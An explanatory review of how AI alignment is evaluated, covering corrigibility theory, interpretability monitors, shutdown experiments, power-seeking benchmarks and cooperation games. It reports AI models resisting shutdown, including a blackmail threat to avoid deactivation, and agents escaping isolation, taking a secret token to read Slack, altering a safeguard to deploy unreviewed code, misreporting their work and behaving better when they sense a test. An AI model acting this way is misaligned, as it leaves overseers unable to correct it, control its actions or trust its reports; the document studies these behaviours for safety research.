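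Probes can find only what somebody has trained them to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary words. It uses two copies of the model under study:

internal activity → first copy → written description → second copy → reconstructed activity

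The researchers train the copies together to make the reconstructed activity as close as possible to the original. The second copy receives only the first copy's description, so that description has to contain information useful for the reconstruction.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

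But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description that mentions a test could mean that the model believes it is in one, is considering the possibility, or is just thinking about tests. Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, as an early result, that an improved version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Finding a concept doesn't show what the model believes about it either.

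Developers need such tools more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey thinks these tools are promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

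When lies are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate monitor would be false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements, and that one statement in 10,000 is a lie. In a million statements, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag about 10,000 honest statements, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Investigators could use the alarms to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence before concluding that a model had lied.

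Developers can't safely make a model honest by training it until the alarms stop, because it might instead learn to hide the signal that triggers them.

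## Accepting correction and declining power

A model that had learned to hide its lies would be much less dangerous if its developers could still switch it off or retrain it. Willingness to allow this and willingness to turn down power are both leading candidates for indicators of alignment. Accepting correction or declining power would hinder almost any goal a misaligned agent might have, while an agent that wants people to stay in charge would lose much less by doing so.

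### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents usually have reasons to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

1. tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
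3. repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
4. preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Corrigibility requires more than not resisting correction. A system that notices a loose wire in its shutdown button and doesn't report it isn't corrigible, even if it would never cut the wire itself.

### Why a robot would block its off switch

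Suppose a medical robot expects to cure 100 malaria patients today if it keeps running and none if its programmers switch it off. It thinks there is a 40% chance that they will press its shutdown button. It could spend part of the morning blocking the button, which would cost it five patients but cut the chance of a press to 10%. If it only wants to cure as many people as possible, it compares:

leave the button alone: 0.6 × 100 = 60

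block the button: 0.9 × 95 = 85.5

The robot therefore blocks the shutdown button. It would make the same calculation if its goal were to make paperclips, so having a good goal doesn't make a system corrigible.

The obvious remedy is to give the robot a reward, c, for shutting down when someone presses the button. But for the same five patients, the robot could also alarm its programmers so badly that the chance of a press rises to 90%.

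| Reward for shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 85.5 | 9.5 | Blocks the button |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 | Leaves it alone |
| 150 | 120 | 100.5 | 144.5 | Provokes a press |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that can make a press less likely by accepting some loss will do so whenever c is low enough, and one that can make a press more likely in this way will do so whenever c is high enough. In this example, the robot leaves the button alone only if c is between 85 and 101. If c is higher, the robot might deliberately do harm to get somebody to press the button.

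One solution is to set c equal to the most the robot could achieve if nobody pressed the button, which here is 100. But c has to keep matching that maximum. If the robot discovers how to cure 200 patients a day and c stays at 100, blocking the button is worth 185.5 and leaving it alone only 160. The robot also has no reason to repair a broken button. If the repair would mean curing one fewer patient, a robot that leaves the button broken expects 100 and one that repairs it expects 99.4.

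Other simple fixes fail too. If a designer added penalties for deception and for tampering with the button, an agent that still wanted to avoid correction would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't reliably help either. An agent told to learn what satisfies people most might study which drugs work best, then resist when its programmers try to stop it from drugging everyone.

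A more radical proposal, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024), is to make shutdown the AI's goal. Such an AI would shut itself down if it gained control of its off-button. This might make the AI safer, but it would also pass any test of whether it accepted shutdown, even if it didn't care about people at all.

### When somebody asks it to stop

The robot in the example only estimates the chance of a press, and nobody has asked it to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this omission matters. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks than leave them, but it drops them when he tells it to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when somebody asks.

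One reason is that a request carries information. Suppose the programmers' request convinces the malaria robot that there is a 20% chance its treatment is doing terrible harm, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so the robot prefers to stop, which is worth 0. A paperclip maximiser could believe the same warning and carry on, because harm to patients doesn't reduce the number of paperclips.

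Thorstad uses this argument to question whether shutdown is as hard a problem as people think. The argument also helps explain why accepting shutdown could indicate alignment, because the warning gives an aligned agent a reason to stop that a misaligned one lacks.

The argument works less well for an agent that trusts its own judgement more than its programmers'. If the malaria robot is certain that its treatment is safe, the request to stop won't change its mind, and it will resist even when it is wrong. A corrigible robot would stop even if it were certain.

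Thorstad also doubts a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so its training can't be used to predict how it will act in new situations. In some of those situations, most of the reward functions that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training can carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

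He is probably right that models generalise better than this, but it matters what they generalise. A model could learn that it should honour shutdown requests, or that it should do so only when somebody is likely to check, and its training record might look the same either way.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time.

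This resistance is less alarming than it sounds, because the models had been given a task and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted 2% of the time. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, and its rate fell to 2% only after the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

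Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, which they could do by asking for the next problem. None of them resisted, even when the researchers said the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

Most of the original resistance therefore looks like confusion about which instruction took priority. The experiment is also a poor test of long-term aims, because a model that had them would lose very little by abandoning a maths quiz while its developer was still running thousands of other copies. The threat of replacement raises the stakes, and it is mildly encouraging that the models also complied under that threat, if they believed it.

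Another experiment is harder to explain as confusion. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had given it a task that called for blackmail. Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks much more evidence is needed to show that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe.

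Developers can also train an agent not to care how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this with small agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. They wanted the agents to choose at random between short and long games, and measured this with a neutrality score:

neutrality = −sum over game lengths of P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the long game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

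Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, a neutral agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary one learns to get all ten. Neutral agents would also be just as neutral if the coins were other people's savings, so an examiner can't treat their indifference to being switched off as evidence that the rest of their behaviour is good.

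### Would a model want different values?

A shutdown is a crude correction, and developers more often want to change what a model values. In the study that found GPT-4o valuing lives by nationality, Mazeika and colleagues also calculated a corrigibility score. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked and described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed. They then measured how large each reversal would be:

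severity = |U(x) − U(y)|

U(x) and U(y) are the model's present utilities for the two outcomes. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of a preference reversal and the utility the model assigns to the future containing it. A low score means the model assigns the least utility to futures in which its strongest preferences are reversed. Larger models had lower scores.

Suppose a model slightly prefers a kayak to a parrot and strongly prefers less poverty to more. A low score means that it would mind a reversal of its preference about poverty more than a reversal of its preference about kayaks, as would most decent people. A person can also dislike a change and still allow it, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model would resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

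Differences in how coherent the models' preferences are may also explain some of the trend. If a small model's preferences are mostly noise, it has few strong preferences to defend, so its score should be closer to zero whatever its attitude to correction. The score would be more useful if researchers compared models with equally coherent preferences, and if the questions distinguished a developer fixing a mistake from a thief tampering with the model.

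In the same study, researchers measured models' attitudes to power by rating how much power each outcome would give an AI and correlating these ratings with each model's utilities. They distinguished coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. Utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, regardless of the model's scale. In larger models, the correlation with coercive power was usually strongly negative, though a few capable models were exceptions. Some models also tended to assign higher utility to outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied, with correlations above 50%.

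The convergence argument would predict the liking for non-coercive power, but that liking may have an innocent explanation, because money and influence also help with good projects. The dislike of coercive power is reassuring, though a model gives up nothing by stating it on a questionnaire.

### Power that earns points

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues built in 2023, tests whether players decline power when doing so lowers their score. In each of its 134 text adventures, a player reads scenes, chooses what to do next and earns points for achievements in the story. Labels on the scenes record when a choice gains the player power, harms other characters or breaks a moral rule, for instance by lying or stealing. The benchmark compares each player's totals with those of a player who chooses at random.

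Ruthless choices often earn a player points, and agents that Pan and colleagues trained only to earn points tended to behave worse than agents they had steered towards moral choices. A model that turns down a throne in one of these stories may therefore be giving up points. This makes the stories a better test than a questionnaire, at least for a model that is trying to maximize its score.

But MACHIAVELLI is still a game. Many kind people seize power in games, and a model may treat the game as a request for an exciting story. This is one reason not to read much into the finding that more capable chat models ranked lower for safety on it. Another is that their scores barely differed.

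### Staying within the job

AI agents now have chances to take modest but real power in the form of passwords, permissions and access to other people's computers. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

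OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether models stay within their instructions, including one that the company designed after this incident. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring system has blocked a command | Retrying it or getting round the monitor | 5% | 0% |
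| A warning or access error stands in the way | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment or data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |

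The hacking test comes closest to requiring the model to give up a chance of success in order to behave well. The model's task was to capture a "flag", a hidden piece of text, from a system that was extremely hard to break into. OpenAI had planted another flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but off limits. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time but never attacked the planted flag, although a model aiming only to capture flags would have had reason to try. OpenAI warns that this test covers two planted services in unusual conditions and can't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

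Telling Sol, the weaker performer, when to ask for permission cut its failures on office tasks by more than half, much as clearer wording stopped most models from resisting shutdown. Astra improved only slightly with the same instructions because it already behaved fairly well without them. Respecting an unstated limit is better evidence of alignment than respecting one in the prompt, because the model has to work out what people would want and then act on it.

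OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, letting each model take over at the end of the task with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard stopped Astra from deploying unreviewed code, so it changed the safeguard.

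OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. If so, Astra sought the token only to fix the notifications. This is different from accumulating power for a hidden purpose, and an examiner can't tell which one to worry about from a score that counts both as "misalignment". Astra's behaviour is still a failure of alignment, because people who ask for help with notifications don't expect an agent to read their colleagues' messages.

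### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not good enough on these traits. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

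The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it had got worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

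Exceeding instructions and misreporting make each other worse. When an agent exceeds its instructions and reports it, the user can undo the damage and the developer can correct the agent, but if it misreports what it did, nobody knows there is anything to correct. That is why Soares and colleagues include not deceiving the programmers in their definition of corrigibility.

The case also suggests that respect for limits doesn't simply follow from ability. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and followed its instructions' limits better, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable still, followed them less well than GPT-6 Astra. Two comparisons among one company's models can't establish a rule, but the results are what we would expect if these traits depend mostly on how developers train a model.

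### Behaving well for the examiner

A misaligned model that recognises a test can accept shutdown, refuse extra access and wait. Suppose that, measured by its own goals, it would lose 10 points by accepting a small correction. Resisting would avoid that loss, but its developers would then retrain it completely, ending its 20% chance of gaining 1,000 points later. That chance is worth 200 points on average, so the model would comply. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to escape correction.

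Models often recognise tests, and some behave better when they do, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a prompt mentioned a benchmark. The newsletter Transformer raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra may have been pretending to be well behaved to pass. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test about 10% of the time, compared with about 3% for Sol.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better record by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't account for the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and this check would miss that.

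Awareness can distort results in the other direction too. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly thinks nothing in its environment is real. An examiner would then see recklessness in a model that might have been careful if it had known people could get hurt.

More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute created scenarios that none of the models it tested could reliably tell apart from real use. The scenarios varied factors including how independently the model worked and whether it faced replacement. Souly still lists models' awareness of tests as a limitation, and later models may recognize scenarios that today's models don't.

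Until tests are harder for models to recognise, failures will be more informative than passes, just as a model's confession that it is misaligned is stronger evidence than a denial. A developer could therefore reasonably withhold a model for failing such tests and still have little confidence in one that passes.

### Whose corrections?

A corrigible system cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a correction, even if they are wrong or wicked. For example, a hospital might use an AI to decide which patients need treatment first, and a new owner might want the AI to favour patients who pay more. A fully corrigible AI would let the owner make that change and help keep the owner's controls working afterwards.

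Corrigibility is evidence that a system won't pursue its own aims against the people who run it, but it is almost no evidence about whether those people's aims are good. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator may accept every correction. It would be aligned with the dictator but badly misaligned with the people it affected.

Some of this worry comes from confusing corrigibility with obedience. None of the four requirements obliges a system to carry out every order. The hospital's AI could refuse to rank patients by wealth, say why, and still let the owner switch it off. The refusal would protect patients from an owner who needed the AI's help and had no time to retrain it. But an owner with the skill to retrain it could remove the refusal, and a corrigible AI would not stop them.

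An AI that resisted bad owners would have to decide who counted as bad. People would then depend on its judgement, with no way to correct the AI if it was wrong, and a misaligned AI could also justify resisting by claiming that its owners were bad. Corrigibility is the safer choice while nobody can check an AI's values well, provided that laws, courts and other people can restrain its owners.

Tests of whether an AI declines power have a similar gap, because an AI loyal to the wrong person may want no power for itself. It could help a general plan a coup without gaining power itself, so an examiner should also measure how much power it is willing to help other people take.

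## Kindness and cooperation

Kindness means caring how others fare for their own sake. An AI that helps a general plan a coup doesn't seem to care much about the people the general will rule, even if it wants no power for itself. Kindness is easy to confuse with cooperation, because both lead an agent to give something up to help others. But a selfish agent will also cooperate if it expects enough in return.

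### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are common payoffs, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

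Repeating the game can change this. Suppose B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Let δ be the value to A of a point in the next round, relative to a point now. If A is perfectly patient and thinks there is an 80% chance of another round, δ is 0.8.

always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ 1/2, because multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives the condition 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

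A selfish agent will therefore cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This is true whether it wants to use its points to make vaccines or paperclips, so cooperation with someone who can retaliate is poor evidence of alignment.

Language models can switch between defection and cooperation in much this way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games of this general kind. When they played once, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, the average rose from 7% to 59% when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. They had been told to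 be selfish, so the experiment can't show how kind they would otherwise be, but they didn't need kindness to cooperate.

### When the other player can't retaliate

Now suppose B has to keep cooperating whatever A does, like a customer with only one possible supplier. A gets 5 points a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a selfish A will defect however patient it is. A has the same incentive in the last round of a game, because B can't retaliate afterward.

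An agent that cares about B can still cooperate. If A values each of B's points at w times one of its own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to A and defecting is worth 5. A therefore cooperates if w is at least 2/3, however patient it is.

The informative case is therefore how an agent treats those who can't reward or punish it. For much the same reason, people judge dinner companions by how they treat the waiter. But a model that thinks its developers are watching has a reason to be kind even to those who can't reward or punish it, just as a companion who knows they are being judged has a reason to be polite to the waiter.

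Economists use two games to separate generosity from fear of retaliation, as *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, so even a selfish first player has a reason to offer a decent share.

Li and Shirado, whose experiments found that reasoning often made models contribute less to a common pot, also had them play the dictator game and a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, 100 times each:

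| Model | Average share given away as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% |
| o1 | 42.0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% |

DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its money but almost never cooperated, so a model's cooperation rate can be a very poor guide to its generosity. The dictator game is also an imperfect measure of kindness, because the money and the recipient were imaginary and an equal split may just be the most familiar answer.

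### Do more intelligent agents cooperate more?

Some people expect intelligence to make agents more cooperative in general, because intelligent agents can see further ahead and understand what others want. If they are right, capable AI may be less dangerous than it seems.

Some human evidence supports this. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found that groups with higher intelligence-test scores learned to cooperate more in repeated games. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a quick gain against later losses. But cooperation benefits the player in those situations, so the higher-scoring players may have been better at pursuing their own interests rather than kinder. Intelligent people also depend on other people's goodwill throughout their lives, and a very powerful AI might not.

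Other human evidence suggests the opposite. Li and Shirado cite work by David Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute to a common pot, which could mean that reflection made them more selfish. Researchers still dispute that interpretation, and thinking for longer isn't the same as being more intelligent.

Capable language models don't reliably cooperate, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information that they had to exchange to finish their tasks. There was no penalty for sending information, and the copies were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

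The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best result, so it could request what it needed and finish its tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%, so its main failure was in sharing. Small payments for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information.

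Across the eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be quite different, but o3 clearly shows that a capable model will not necessarily help when asked.

As AI models improved, cooperation also fell among one company's models and rose among another's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, so training probably affects cooperation more than intelligence does.

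### The last round

Affonso's games included a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models were told that it would last ten rounds, and the most advanced ones played against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's previous move.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. A test that stopped after nine rounds would not have shown the clearest difference between the two models.

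Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. This looks more like fairness than unconditional concern, though Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. Kindness to a simple program would also be odd, since the program has no use for points. The most advanced models played each opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise.

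A model may also cooperate in the last round because it hasn't noticed that it could safely defect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a smaller model that kept contributing its usual amount in a final round, even when the prompt identified the round as final, and attributes this to habit rather than calculation. An examiner should therefore first check that the model knows what a selfish player would do.

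Selfish players have a reason to keep cooperating when they don't know when the game will end, so hiding the end doesn't help distinguish them from kind players. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know when the game would end cooperated about 90% of the time through all 15 rounds, which either kind or selfish models could have done.

### Peasants, animals and other AIs

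Evidence on how models treat weaker parties is limited. The main experiments involve imaginary peasants, animals and other AI systems, and none compares aligned models with equally capable misaligned ones.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if it fell below $12. In one version, three "peasants" could take up to $30 each, and then a "king" could take everything that remained.

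Across 11 models, the pool survived all 12 rounds 72.7% less often with a king than among equals. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, the pool survived 87.3% less often than among equals. With a "boss", who moved last but had the same $30 limit as everyone else, it survived 34.5% less often. Borah ran each version only five times per model, so results for individual models are rough.

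Much of this was foolish rather than unkind, because a king that empties the pool also loses its own future income. GPT-4o-mini usually emptied it in the first round, although it answered every question correctly in a separate test of how much players could safely take.

The last round is more informative than the earlier ones. In example runs where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 took little as king until the final round and then took a large share. Each player's payoff was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left. Taking another $3 therefore raised the king's payoff by 0.25 and lowered the peasants' combined payoff by 2.25. A king that valued the peasants' payoffs at more than a ninth of its own would have left the money in the pool. Its earlier restraint is what we would expect from self-interest, since preserving the pool let it take more later.

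Animals have even less power than Borah's peasants. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten models 156 requests for exciting trips, without mentioning animal welfare. Someone who wanted a traditional spectacle in Seville, for example, could get a bullfight or a flamenco show.

Claude Opus 4.8 avoided animal exploitation 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19%, compared with 65% for choosing at random. The harmful option was by design the closest match to each request, so a low score partly means that the model gave users what they seemed to want.

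When the prompt said that the agent worked for an ethical travel company, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Many of them could evidently recognise the harm but didn't act on it until their employer seemed to care. They also generally did better on activities whose welfare problems get more attention. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. They may have learned which activities are controversial rather than learned to care about animals.

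*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in what models say. The models almost always refused to elaborate on statements justifying harm to cats, dogs or dolphins, but often elaborated on such statements about pigs, cows and chickens.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests how five models treat other AI systems. In seven kinds of task, a model could show consideration for another system, for example by comforting an AI assistant after a hostile review, giving up its place in a computing queue, or adding safeguards to an experiment on another model. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time, and the other four models between 27% and 32%.

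Some of Claude's behaviour is consistent with genuine concern. It helped more when another agent expressed more distress, and intervened less often when doing so would leave more of its other work undone. But it also favoured its own model family. In one task, the other model's label clearly affected how often Claude shared resources, while the model's real identity had no clear effect. Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude and 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT.

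Claude also expressed more concern about experiments on larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between concern and size across 66 models. This could be sensible if larger models are more likely to have experiences that matter, though nobody knows whether any do. It could also be a habit of taking impressive systems more seriously. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent concern, which could have another cause, such as a general aversion to anything that resembles harm.

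### Training for virtues instead of goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks developers should aim for virtues directly. In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), he proposes integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness, the qualities he would most like politicians to have.

He prefers them to three other targets. An AI with goals for the world has a reason to seize power from people who disagree with those goals or don't trust it to pursue them. Fixed rules are safer but too rigid, because something harmless for one AI to do might be very harmful if a million did it. An obedient AI will help its user harm everybody else.

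He argues that virtues are more flexible than rules. An honest AI will try to make sure people understand, while one that follows a rule against lying may still mislead them. He also thinks people agree more about virtues than about goals, and that virtues such as honesty help groups of agents trust one another. He concedes that virtues leave an AI more freedom to decide how to act, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked.

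One critic under the post asks "Kind to who?" If the answer is every sentient being, the critic doubts that a future ruled by kindness would contain many humans. The critic also asks whom a dutiful AI would serve, since it could be the best person or the worst. The post doesn't settle either question. Duty seems the more serious problem for an examiner because a dutiful AI, like a corrigible one, could serve bad people.

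Another critic argues that anyone who could reliably instil these virtues could probably instil something better, such as valuing humanity in the way we would want. One reply is that people roughly know how to raise virtuous children, and can even train dogs to be good, but have no comparable way to produce good maximisers. The critic answers that children are born with much of the necessary machinery and AI systems aren't. The critic seems right that aiming for virtues doesn't make reliable training easy, but virtues may still be the safer target if training is unreliable, because slightly missing them would probably do less harm than slightly missing the alternative.

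Ngo changed the post in response to some criticism. He had suggested that an AI's awareness of its situation would be an advantage, because virtues depend on context. A critic pointed out that developers sometimes need a model to mistake a trap for a real situation. Ngo agreed that his proposal doesn't solve this problem and softened the claim. When another critic asked why virtues depend on context any more than other values do, he rewrote the passage with examples. A virtuous AI might treat an instruction from a president differently from one given by an ordinary person, and an instruction to many AIs differently from an instruction to one.

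Another objection is that people may agree on virtues partly because they have to live together, and because those who ignore the rules usually suffer for it. Advanced AI could free its owners from that pressure, and a sufficiently powerful AI would be free of it too. Virtues that depended on it might then disappear, as Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation did in the tenth round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

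Ngo also hopes that a virtuous AI would keep its values even if someone tried to train it to do harm. This resistance would be valuable if the AI's virtues were right, but would conflict with corrigibility if they were slightly wrong. Cassel and colleagues warn, for example, that an AI that cares about other AIs might protect them from monitoring or shutdown. If it also resisted retraining, its developers would have trouble correcting that misplaced kindness.
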